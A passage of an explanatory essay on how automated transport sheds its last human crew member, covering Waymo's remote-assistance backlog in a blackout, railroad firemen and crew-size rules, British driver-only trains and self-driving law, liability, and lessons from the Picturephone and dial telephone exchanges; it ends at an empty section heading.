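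Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. But the cars sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The agents fell behind, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

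Invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, so that 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five minutes, 200 requests arrive every minute, and the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes

$$\frac{600}{140} \approx 4.3 \text{ minutes}$$

to reach the front. A car that waits four minutes at a junction also becomes an obstacle for other cars, which may then need help themselves. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who deals with one car at a time may not see which car has to move first.

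One helper can serve dozens of cars because the cars usually need help at different times. In a blackout, many cars need help at once, much as ice crystals blocked the speed probes on Air France 447 at the same time. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck foresaw that a pilot on the ground could be suddenly overloaded in the same way.

The power failure also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). More agents would not help a car that cannot reach them. Axios raises the possibility that hundreds of stalled cars could block emergency routes after an earthquake or during a fire. This seems a fair concern, because a car that stops safely for its own passengers can still block an ambulance.

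Waymo ended the jam by telling its cars to pull over and park, then bringing them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with software that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. That should reduce requests for remote help in the next blackout, but a different kind of emergency could still cause a spike. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if the staff are overstretched. This limits the queue but leaves fewer cars available when something has gone wrong in the city.

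### The saving comes when the last person leaves

Suppose everyone involved costs $30 an hour. A vehicle with $p$ people assigned to it full-time and one remote helper for every $n$ vehicles costs

$$30 \times \left(p + \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ dollars per hour}$$

in labour. With an ordinary driver and no remote help, the cost is simply $30.

| Arrangement | Labour cost per vehicle-hour |
|---|---|
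| Ordinary driver | $30 |
| Observer aboard, one remote helper for ten vehicles | $33 |
| Employee in a trailing car, one remote helper for ten vehicles | $33, plus the second car |
| Nobody aboard, one remote helper for ten vehicles | $3 |
| Nobody aboard, one remote helper for 40 vehicles | $0.75 |

A company that automates the driving but keeps an observer pays more than it did before. Better software doesn't reduce that cost until the company can remove the observer, at which point it drops by $30 all at once. London faced the same problem with its driverless trains because it expected to keep an attendant on each one.

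A company can cross this threshold one vehicle at a time. If a share $s$ of its fleet still has a staff member aboard, the average cost is $30s + 3$ dollars an hour. The fleet costs less to staff than one with ordinary drivers when $s$ is below 90%. A mixed fleet like Tesla's in early 2026 can therefore save some money once more than a tenth of its cars run without staff aboard, provided nobody is following them.

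Once no staff remain in the vehicle, cutting remote staff saves much less. At $30 an hour, going from ten vehicles per helper to 40 saves only $2.25 per vehicle per hour. Waymo's figures suggest that the remaining cost is small. With 70 agents on duty around the clock, it uses 11,760 agent-hours a week for about 400,000 rides, or 34 rides per agent-hour. At the same wage, that comes to 88 cents a ride, and less if agents in the Philippines earn less. A driver on that wage would cost $10 for a 20-minute trip. Companies will therefore probably keep their remote helpers for a long time, even if the cars seldom need them.

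Helpers cost more per vehicle in small fleets, because someone has to be on duty even if only five cars are running. In that case, the helper costs $6 per vehicle-hour. Covering one post day and night takes at least four full-time employees.

A driverless fleet can still employ many people. Waymo says remote helpers are a small share of the people who support its fleet, who also include mechanics, cleaners and depot staff. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers for every car. Those workers would not all have been on duty at once, and ordinary taxis also need cleaning and repairs.

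Truck owners have a second reason to want an empty cab. American rules limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving before a long rest, and the roughly 1,000-mile trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes around 15. A truck with no one aboard could drive straight through, while one with an observer may have to stop if the observer counts as its driver. In December 2026 Samsara extended its logging tools to driverless trucks from Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*. Trucking firms can use the tools to report the automated stretches of a trip without counting those hours against any driver.

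## How do unions, laws and liability set the pace?

A company that automates a vehicle usually saves money only when it removes the last crew member, and a contract or a law can keep that person aboard long after the original job has gone. American railroads kept firemen for more than thirty years on locomotives that had no fire to tend. The firemen's union could threaten to stop the country's freight, but it also had safety arguments, some of which were stronger than its opponents admitted.

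### A fireman with no fire

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire to keep up the steam while the engineer drove. In 1937, when railroads owned only a few diesels, they agreed with the firemen's union to put a fireman on nearly all of them. The agreement cost little at first, but once diesels had replaced the steam engines, it covered almost every train in the country.

The agreement exempted small yard engines, which sort cars into trains, if they had less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels. The union still complained about some engines under that limit. Presidential Emergency Board No. 61's *PEB 061 Report* describes a strike ballot that the union sent to its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad in November 1947. In the accompanying letter, the union objected to three yard diesels that ran without firemen and had 88,000 pounds on their driving wheels.

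A three-year truce over work rules ended on 31 October 1959. Two days later, according to Horowitz's *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, the railroads announced that they wanted to decide for themselves when a freight or yard diesel needed a fireman. Their proposal did not affect firemen on passenger trains. They said that all the work rules they considered wasteful, including the one requiring firemen, cost them more than $500 million a year.

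A presidential commission then studied the question for 13 months and reported in February 1962 that firemen on freight and yard diesels were rarely necessary for safety. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) describes the commission's plan to end most of the jobs by attrition, without replacing firemen who left, and to give benefits to junior firemen who had to go sooner. The railroads agreed to bargain on those terms, but the unions refused.

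President Kennedy appointed Presidential Emergency Board No. 154 in April 1963. The *PEB 154 Report* explains that the board had no time to redo the commission's work, so it tried to mediate and failed. With a national strike close, Congress ordered binding arbitration in August, which *Time* called the first arbitration that Congress had imposed in peacetime.

### The award of 1963

The arbitrators ruled on 26 November 1963 that the railroads could do without almost all their 33,000 freight and yard firemen. The union could keep firemen on 10% of crews and choose those crews on grounds of safety or heavy workload.

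The arbitrators thought firemen were unnecessary on road freight trains because the head brakeman usually rode in the cab too. Firemen did useful work, such as keeping a lookout, and *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970) quotes the arbitrators' finding that there was "no evidence" for the newspaper claim that railroads paid firemen to do nothing.

A yard engine was a harder case, because the engineer could be alone in the cab. The arbitrators did not let a railroad run one without a fireman until it had fitted a working dead-man control, which stops the engine if the engineer lets go, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R.* (1969). The control covered only part of the fireman's job, because it protected against an engineer collapsing but not against one misreading a signal.

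By 1970 the award had eliminated 18,000 jobs, more than half of the 33,000. About 20,000 firemen remained, including those on passenger trains. The railroads said they had saved over $1 billion in six years, and that restoring the 18,000 jobs would have cost $233 million in 1969:

$$\frac{\$233{,}000{,}000}{18{,}000} \approx \$12{,}900 \text{ per job per year.}$$

The railroads were paying $179 million for the firemen they still had, or only about $8,950 each if that sum covered all 20,000. It may have excluded passenger firemen, who were not in dispute. If it included them, the railroads were putting a rather high price on the lost jobs. Either way, the cost mattered to the railroads, because the full $412 million would have been about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income.

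### Was the fireman a safety device?

Congress had limited the award to two years, so the dispute came back. In July 1970 the union struck three railroads, the industry threatened to shut down all the others, and President Nixon appointed another board.

The union brought statistical charts and expert witnesses to show that accident rates had risen because there were fewer firemen. Doctors testified about the stress on an engineer who worked without a fireman. The union also pointed out that engineers had traditionally started as firemen and that the railroads were now short of engineers. The railroads replied that the change in accidents had little or nothing to do with firemen, and that newer equipment had made firemen even less necessary than in 1963.

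Presidential Emergency Board No. 177 found the union's new evidence too weak to overturn what every earlier neutral panel had concluded. That seems right about the charts, since a rise in accidents after 1963 could have come from worse track, heavier trains or other changes in the same years. Comparing crews with and without firemen would not have settled the question either. The union had chosen which 10% of crews kept firemen, partly based on how difficult their runs were. If those crews had more accidents, the difficulty of the runs might have been the cause.

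The evidence showed only that a third or fourth person added little to safety when a brakeman was already in the cab, not that a second person was useless. The union's point about training was also sound, and the board recommended a new programme to qualify employees as engineers or conductors.

The board's solution was to combine the jobs of fireman and brakeman. New workers would do both jobs, nobody hired from then on would become a fireman, and existing firemen would keep their protection until they left. Combining the jobs had become possible because four unions had merged in 1969, so firemen and brakemen no longer belonged to rival unions. The plan also included a day, which the board called "Sadie Hawkins Day", when firemen whom the 1963 award had pushed into worse jobs could choose again in order of seniority.

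The two sides settled on attrition in 1972, which is slow. If 5% of a workforce leaves each year and nobody replaces them, about half the jobs still exist after 13 years. A railroad that accepts this gives up years of savings to avoid a strike, much as the Paris metro did when it found other work for Line 1's drivers. Airlines had a similar fight over the flight engineer, but in 1981 they got a clear ruling on new aircraft.

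### The last two people on a freight train

American freight crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. The brakeman, whose presence had justified removing the fireman, mostly disappeared too. The remaining two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars and deals with breakdowns. The present dispute is about removing the conductor, and it differs from the dispute over the fireman because it would leave the engineer alone on the train.

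In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew ran away and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented it. The accident still started a decade of rule-making in the United States:

- In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, proposed a general minimum of two.
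- In 2019 it withdrew the proposal because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and tried to block state laws requiring larger crews.
- In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal.
- In April 2024 the agency issued a rule requiring two.

The 2024 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, is looser than it sounds:

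| Railroad | One-person crew |
|---|---|
| Small or regional, already using one for two years by June 2024 | May continue, even with hazardous cargo, after notifying the agency |
| Small or regional, starting new, no hazardous cargo | May start after notifying the agency |
| Small or regional, starting new, hazardous cargo | Needs approval |
| One of the largest railroads | Needs approval |

To get approval, a railroad has to show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. This again requires an equivalent level of safety and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the person. Small railroads that only notify the agency must also have an alerter in the locomotive, a device that sounds an alarm and then brakes the train if the engineer does nothing for a while. It does much the same job as the dead-man control of 1963.

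### What the accident data can show

The Federal Railroad Administration cites a 41% rise in the rate of accidents caused by human error, from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. The Trains article *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews* quotes an industry leader who cites a 27% fall in the overall accident rate since 2000. These figures cover different accidents and different years, so they can both be true.

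Neither figure is very relevant to crew size. The largest railroads run all their main-line trains with at least two people, so crews of two or more probably made most of the human errors behind that 41% rise. If anything, the rise shows that errors can become more common even with a second person aboard, but it doesn't show whether one person working alone would have made more.

A direct comparison would be difficult even with better records. If one-person trains ran 10 million miles in a year, they would have about 13 accidents from human error at the 2022 rate, but chance alone could easily make that 7 or 20. Even if their true rate were 50% higher, the extra accidents might be mistaken for bad luck. Disasters like Lac-Mégantic are too rare to compare at all. One-person trains also tend to run on small, simple railroads, so a good record there would be weak evidence about the safety of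 a three-mile freight train on a busy main line.

The agency admits that it lacks the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. Its better evidence is about particular tasks. One person can't secure a train with hand brakes and check that they hold without breaking the agency's own braking rules. The automatic system that stops trains before a collision doesn't perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. Witnesses described conductors who uncoupled cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing, and one who ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to wave a child off the track. These accounts don't show how often such events happen, but they identify work that somebody or something else would have to do, and a regulator can check whether that work is covered.

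### The court case

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule in court. In August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The majority held that a safety agency may act before it has statistics and need not wait for the harm to occur. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the agency had not named a single accident caused by having one crew member instead of two, and that it had reached opposite conclusions in 2019 and 2024 from largely the same data.

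I think her second point is accurate as a description, though it doesn't settle which conclusion was better.

Because there is no good data either way, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2019 the agency expected proof from those who wanted a second person, and in 2024 it expected proof from those who wanted to do without one.

The judges also disagreed about cost. The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, counting no wages because the largest railroads already use two-person crews. The railroads argued that without the rule they would have switched to one-person crews and saved wages, and Branch thought that leaving out labour costs made the rule arbitrary. The majority discounted those savings, partly because the agency might approve one-person crews, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The rule's costs and benefits both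 depend on whether the railroads would otherwise have cut their crews, and both are close to zero if they would have kept two people anyway.

For now, union contracts would keep the conductor aboard even without the FRA's crew size rule, because labour agreements are the reason no large railroad uses one-person crews (Vantuono, *FRA Crew Size Rule*). With the rule in place, a railroad can't simply buy the conductor out in the next round of bargaining. The Trump administration has defended the rule, which was issued under President Biden, and the engineers' union, BLET, thanked it for doing so. In September 2026 the industry asked the full 11th Circuit to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*).

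### Britain's driver-only trains

British unions have fought over a smaller change, running trains without a guard. On these driver-only trains, the driver closes the doors using mirrors or camera screens. British Rail's new electric trains between Bedford and London stood idle for months in the early 1980s while the unions resisted driver-only operation.

The worst recent dispute began in 2016 on Southern, which runs commuter trains south of London. Southern gave its drivers control of the doors and turned its guards into "on-board supervisors". The guards' union argued that a guard sees the platform better than a driver looking at small screens, and that passengers need trained help in an emergency. The company replied that many British trains had run this way for decades. In January 2017 the Office of Rail and Road found the method safe, provided the equipment, procedures and training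 were suitable.

The drivers' union settled that November for a pay rise of 28.5% over five years and a promise of a second trained person on the trains, except in unusual circumstances. The exceptions gave the company much of what it wanted, because a train could still leave when its supervisor failed to turn up. Southern kept most of these staff but no longer needed them to run a train, so the change improved reliability more than it reduced the wage bill.

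### Requiring a person, or allowing an empty seat

Road vehicles have no equivalent of the 1937 agreement, because most motorists are not employees. Truck and taxi drivers are the exception, and their unions have turned to legislatures.

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every automated truck weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, argued that a loaded truck is too dangerous to trust to unproven software, and that thousands of jobs were at stake. Opponents replied that the state's motor vehicle department could already keep unsafe trucks off the road, and that companies would take their business to states such as Texas. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed a similar requirement for robotaxis.

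As a safety measure, such a law has the weakness Bainbridge described, though a person in the cab would still be useful after a breakdown or crash. It protects jobs very effectively, because few companies would buy a self-driving truck and still pay someone to ride in it. The law would be easier to defend on safety grounds if the requirement ended when a company proved its trucks were as safe without the observer, as in the approval process for freight trains.

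Some laws unintentionally require a person on board. A federal rule requires truck drivers to set out warning triangles within ten minutes of stopping on a highway, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Regulators refused to exempt driverless trucks in December 2024, but in October 2025 they gave Aurora a temporary waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

American states mostly decide whether a car may drive with nobody in it, while the federal government regulates how manufacturers build it. California issues a separate permit for each stage, so it could stop Cruise within weeks of its crash. State control lets a company start in a willing state, but a truck that crosses state lines may need a driver in one state but not the next.

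### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain is writing one national system before it allows a general service. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed rules that don't exist yet. The timetable runs as follows:

- In May 2026 the government launched a pilot programme for self-driving vehicles, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self driving vehicles*.
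- In June it published draft safety principles, and took comments on them until 9 September.
- From 7 January 2027 it will restrict the terms that companies may use to market automated vehicles, as Simmons & Simmons report in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).
- During 2027 Parliament is due to vote on the safety principles.
- In the second half of 2027 the full system should start, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

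In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the transport minister Simon Lightwood says an automated vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (Lightwood, 2026). This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison with the average driver, and harder to measure. The draft statement therefore describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the state of the road, instead of setting a crash rate.

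The Act also moves responsibility from the person in the car to companies. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle needs nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator must keep it roadworthy and deal with breakdowns, as the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* explains. The same company could hold both roles.

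### Who answers for a crash?

When a person drives, they are normally liable for careless driving, and an insurer pays. If the driver was at work, the employer usually has to pay as well. The manufacturer is liable only if a defect in the car helped cause the crash.

**When a person supervises**, the law generally still treats her as the driver, but her lawyers and the victim's can both blame the machine. In Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Civil juries can divide the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was reaching for a dropped phone while the car's driver assistance was on. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

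When nobody drives, a crash victim has to claim against a company. In the United States that may mean proving that the software was defective, which takes experts and access to the company's data, whereas proving that a driver ran a red light may take one witness. Britain made claims easier with an Act of 2018, under which the insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under the 2024 Act, a person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drove itself.

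A company might therefore keep a supervisor to have someone else to blame, but this works much better for a carmaker than for a robotaxi company. The carmaker's supervisor is a customer, who is unpaid and has her own insurance. A robotaxi company pays its safety driver and is usually liable for her mistakes, so it would still have to pay most of the damages even though she can be held criminally responsible.

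She is also expensive as a form of insurance. At $30 an hour and 15 miles an hour, a safety driver costs $2 a mile. Waymo's cars have had 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so at that rate supervision would cost

$$\frac{271{,}300{,}000}{183} \times \$2 \approx \$3 \text{ million per injury crash.}$$

Few injury claims are that large. For a fleet that crashed as often as average human drivers in the same places, the figure would be about $530,000, and a supervisor who prevented some of the crashes might save at least as much as she costs. So a new company with an unknown crash rate has good reason to keep a supervisor, but less reason as its record improves. It would still fear a single catastrophic verdict, or losing its permits as Cruise did.

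### Ships: voluntary first, binding later

Shipping has moved more slowly on the same questions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began reviewing its rules for autonomous ships in 2018. In May 2026 it adopted a safety code for cargo ships that run autonomously or under remote control, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, notes that the code also covers these ships when they have crew aboard.

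The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. Countries can try it while the IMO gathers experience. The IMO plans to start drafting a binding version in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, about 14 years after the work began.

Starting with a voluntary code and making it binding later suits autonomous ships while few are in service, because regulators can correct the rules before everyone has built ships to fit them. In 1937, by contrast, the railroads made a binding promise about diesels before they had much experience with them. The drawback is that until 2032 a country can ignore the code, and an autonomous ship may pass through the waters of several countries that treat it differently.

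The code requires an autonomous ship to be as safe as a conventional one, but it handles responsibility differently from the British Act. A ship must still have a master who is responsible for it at all times, even if the master is in an office on shore. This gives a coastguard or a court one identifiable person to hold responsible. But the master could also be held responsible for decisions that software made too quickly for anyone on shore to check.

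## What do video calls and telephone exchanges show about partial adoption?

Adoption can be slow even when no safety regulator delays it. Half a century passed between the first commercial video call service and the year in which most office workers came to depend on video calls. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, owned both its exchanges and the factory that made their equipment, yet it took nearly 60 years to replace the operators who connected local calls by hand.

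Old and new methods coexisted for decades in both cases, but the telephone exchange is the better model for driverless transport because the obstacles AT&T faced were more like those of a metro or a trucking company.

### The Picturephone

AT&T showed the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. The same year it opened public booths in a few office buildings in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

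Picturephone service to offices and homes began in Pittsburgh on 30 June 1970. In the first call, the mayor spoke to the chairman of the aluminium company Alcoa, who was about a block away (Young, 2020, *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*). Each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. The screen was about five inches square and showed a black-and-white picture with half the lines of ordinary television.

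AT&T predicted that its videophone service would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and three million by the mid-1980s. After a year, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide in 1973, after spending an estimated $500 million on research and development since 1966, according to *Our love affair with the videophone*.

In *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, attributes the picturephone's failure to a lack of demand. He argues that the technology was impressive and that cost had little to do with the result, because most people had little need to see the person they were talking to. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* recounts that when Noll asked lecture audiences about picturephones, some people wanted to see the other person, but hardly anyone wanted to be seen.

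A show of hands at a lecture is weak evidence, and Noll probably goes too far in dismissing cost. The researchers Steve Schnaars and Cliff Wymbs later listed cost among five reasons for the Picturephone's failure, and people made a great many video calls once an extra call cost almost nothing. But Noll was right that a telephone call was good enough for most purposes, so even a cheap Picturephone would have had to offer something more.

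### Why a useful service can fail to start

Another problem with the Picturephone was that, unlike an ordinary household appliance, it was useless to a customer unless the people she wanted to call had one too. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that each user's benefit depends on how many others use the same thing.

Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, used a video service as his main example in *A Theory of Interdependent Demand for a Communications Service* (1974). He showed that the same service at the same price can end up with many users or none, depending partly on how many it starts with.

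Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, explains a simple version. Let $f$ be the share of the population that has the service, and let $w$ be what a particular person would pay if everyone had it. That person subscribes if $fw$ is at least the price, $p$. If people's values of $w$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share who want the service is

$$f^* = 1 - \frac{p}{f}.$$

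The number of users is stable only when this share equals the share who already have the service, which happens at zero and at

$$f = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4p}}{2}.$$

At a price of 0.16, the two solutions are 20% and 80%. If 25% of the population has the service, 36% will want it. Once 36% have it, 56% will want it, then 71%, and so on up to 80%. But if only 19% have it at the start, 16% will want to keep it, and after that nobody will. The lower solution, 20%, is the critical mass the company has to reach.

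At any price above 0.25 the service dies out, even though three-quarters of the population would pay more than that if everyone else subscribed. A lower price makes the service easier to start, and at 0.09 the critical mass falls to 10%.

This version unrealistically treats every other subscriber as equally worth calling. Funk (2006), in *New Industry Formation, Inverse Demand Curves and the Rewiring of Networks*, describes early rural telephone lines that typically had fewer than 25 subscribers and often used fences as wires. They were useful because the subscribers were neighbours. Pittsburgh's 33 Picturephones might therefore have been enough if they had belonged to people who often talked to each other.

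Rohlfs suggested giving a new service free to a carefully chosen group for a limited time, or starting with a low price and raising it. Facebook later grew in a similar way by starting in universities, where students already knew each other.

### Conference rooms, broadband and 2020

Video calling had a better chance in company conference rooms than in homes. Many employees could share one expensive set, and a company with two offices could buy the equipment for both ends. But employees still had to book the room and go to it.

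Video calls from the office or home remained hard to sell for years. AT&T's $1,500 colour VideoPhone failed in 1992, as did a wireless version launched in 2000. Then laptops and mobile phones came with cameras, and broadband carried video at little or no extra charge. By the 2010s many people could make a video call without buying anything, but they still mostly telephoned or travelled to meetings.

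In 2020 the pandemic moved activities as varied as board meetings and children's play dates online. The historian Andrew McGee told Young that wars and crises often push people into adopting technology they had thought outlandish. His colleague Chris Harrison, a computer scientist, added that people had already been exposed to video calls when they suddenly needed them. A crisis in 1970 could not have had the same effect, because hardly anyone had the equipment.

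In terms of Rohlfs's model, the pandemic pushed many groups past their critical mass at once. People who had preferred the telephone now had colleagues, customers and grandparents who expected video calls. When the crisis eased, they still had the software and knew how to use it, so there was no reason for use to fall to its earlier level.

Etiquette for video calls took longer to develop than the equipment. People had to work out when to switch the camera off, how to interrupt and how many calls a day were bearable. Harrison was already talking about "Zoom fatigue" in June 2020, and McGee expected new social norms to come after the technology.

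People also found that video suited some occasions better than others. Picturephone trial users had noticed this half a century earlier, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Echo of Innovation*. One thought the system worked well only between people who had already met in person. Others had trouble discussing long tables of statistics when the other side had no copy, or worried about confidential material. Screen sharing has since solved the problem with tables, so an occasion that requires meeting in person may not always require it.

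People now mix video calls with meetings in person. Many office workers divide their week between home and the office, and a salesman may fly out to meet a new customer and then follow up by video. Nobody had to decide in advance which meetings had to be in person, because people could try a video call and travel the next time if it went badly.

### Ninety years from the first automatic switch to the last manual exchange

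In a manual telephone exchange, an operator asked the caller for a number and plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the call. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented an automatic switch in 1889. His local operator was allegedly married to a competitor and redirecting his calls.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine why AT&T took so long to automate its telephone exchanges in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it offered no material savings or improvement in service. In 1917 it began advising its local companies to automate in large cities, and its engineers expected to need 70–80% fewer operators. Norfolk, Virginia, got AT&T's first dial telephones in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island,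 closed in June 1978.

To find out which places changed first, Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages for reports of towns switching to dial. They combined these with AT&T's records and identified 688 cities that had switched by April 1940. They then matched the cities they could to census data:

| First switch to dial | Average adult population in 1910 |
|---|---|
| 1921–1925 | 117,000 |
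| 1926–1930 | 44,000 |
| 1931–1935 | 18,000 |
| 1936–1940 | 9,000 |
| Not by April 1940 | 4,000 |

By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the top 500. Cities where more young women already had jobs, and where operators might have been harder to hire, did not switch sooner.

### The operator's ties to the rest of the business

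Feigenbaum and Gross give two causes for the delay. One is that operators did more than connect calls, and the rest of AT&T's business had developed around them. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, and helped callers who had the wrong number.

To replace the operators, AT&T had to give every customer a telephone with a dial and teach people to use it, which it did through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations. It also had to issue new directories and get regulators to approve new prices. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial to let them dial the first letters of the exchange.

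Their model shows why automating only the switching might not have paid. Suppose automating either switching or a connected activity, such as billing, saves 10 cents, but the two work 15 cents more cheaply if both are manual or both are automatic. Starting from a cost of $1 for a mismatched manual process, the costs are:

| Switching | Billing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Manual | $1.00 − $0.15 = $0.85 |
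| Automatic | Manual | $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90 |
| Automatic | Automatic | $1.00 − $0.20 − $0.15 = $0.65 |

The amounts are invented, but they show how a company can lose money on the first step of a change that would pay off if completed. The company also has to buy new equipment for every connected activity before it gets the full benefit.

The census data fit this account. After a city switched to dial, its telephone company employed roughly a tenth more clerks, managers and electrical engineers. It also kept more than half its operators, who still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. These changes show that the company had to reorganise, but not that reorganising caused the delay. AT&T's early tests suggest that adoption was slow for much of the first thirty years because the switches weren't good enough yet.

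### Why small towns waited

The other cause is that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets until the equipment improved or the town grew. With $Q$ subscribers, an exchange has

$$\frac{Q(Q-1)}{2}$$

possible connections. A town with 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000, while a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. The city has 45 times as many subscribers but about 2,000 times as many possible connections.

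Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows in proportion to the number of possible connections. This probably exaggerates the difference between large and small exchanges, because most pairs of subscribers never call each other. But a call in a big city did take more work, because one operator usually had to pass it to a second, and sometimes a third, at another exchange. In a small town, one operator could connect the call herself, so a machine saved much less work. Many Americans lived in such places, and 43.5% of the population was still rural in 1940.

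The Depression and wartime copper shortages slowed the change, but too briefly to explain how long it took. AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly does not explain it either. Britain and Australia had state-run telephone services and opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain kept some manual exchanges until 1976 and Australia until 1991.

### Comparisons with driverless cars

Writers on driverless cars seem to prefer comparisons other than video calls. The closest is in Viodi's *Driverless* (2021), which likens driverless cars to cable television, broadband and video on demand. Those services had to win one local market at a time and learn how each differed, unlike an internet app, which a company can release everywhere at once. This fits Waymo's city-by-city expansion. The comparison is less useful for understanding safety, because poor cable service doesn't put people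 in danger.

When Chris Urmson ran Google's car project, he compared driverless cars to elevators because of the elevator's profound effect on cities, according to Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are Like Elevators* (2015). Elon Musk has made the same comparison. In one important respect, an elevator is closer to a car than a video call or telephone exchange is, because it can kill someone.

The table compares the two communication technologies with driverless vehicles on the points that matter most for adoption:

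| | Video call | Dial exchange | Driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cost of a failure | A repeated call | A wrong number | Anything from a delay to a death |
| Who decides | The people on the call | The telephone company | The company and a safety regulator |
| Value to the first user | None | Immediate | Immediate |
| Saving from partial adoption | One trip for each meeting replaced | Some wages in each converted exchange | Little until a vehicle runs without staff |

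### Where the video-call comparison breaks down

People learned what video calls were good for by trial and error. A company can't let passengers find the limits of a driverless car in the same way, because mistakes can kill people, including those who never chose to take part in the trial, such as the woman killed by Uber's test car in Tempe. *Four Management Lessons From Self-Driving Cars*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, notes that much office work is free of the difficulties of driving, where errors can have dire consequences. In transport, engineers and regulators therefore have to set many of these limits in advance by defining an operational domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate.

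A sudden crisis is also less likely to speed up automation in transport. The pandemic could spread video calls within weeks because people already had the equipment and needed nobody's approval. A crisis can increase a city's interest in driverless trains, but it doesn't remove the need to straighten platforms or collect crash data over 275 million miles. Neither New York's elevator strike of 1945 nor London's funding crisis during the pandemic led to the quick removal of operators. A shock can also set automation back, as Cruise's crash did.

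Critical mass also matters less for driverless taxis than it did for AT&T's Picturephone. A passenger can ride in a driverless taxi even if nobody else in the city wants one. The service does need enough cars to keep waiting times short, but the company can buy them itself, whereas AT&T could not so easily get a customer's friends to subscribe.

Each meeting held by video also saves a trip, even if the next one is in person. But a truck that drives itself for 90% of a journey saves no wages if a driver has to stay aboard to drive the rest.

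The comparison with video calls works better for whole trips. Uber can send a robotaxi to one passenger in Las Vegas and a human driver to another, much as a company can hold one meeting by video and the next in person. Each robotaxi trip saves a driver's time, even if people still drive most of the others. A lasting mix of robotaxis and human drivers can therefore make economic sense if the company divides the work by place or by vehicle.

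### What transport can learn from the exchanges

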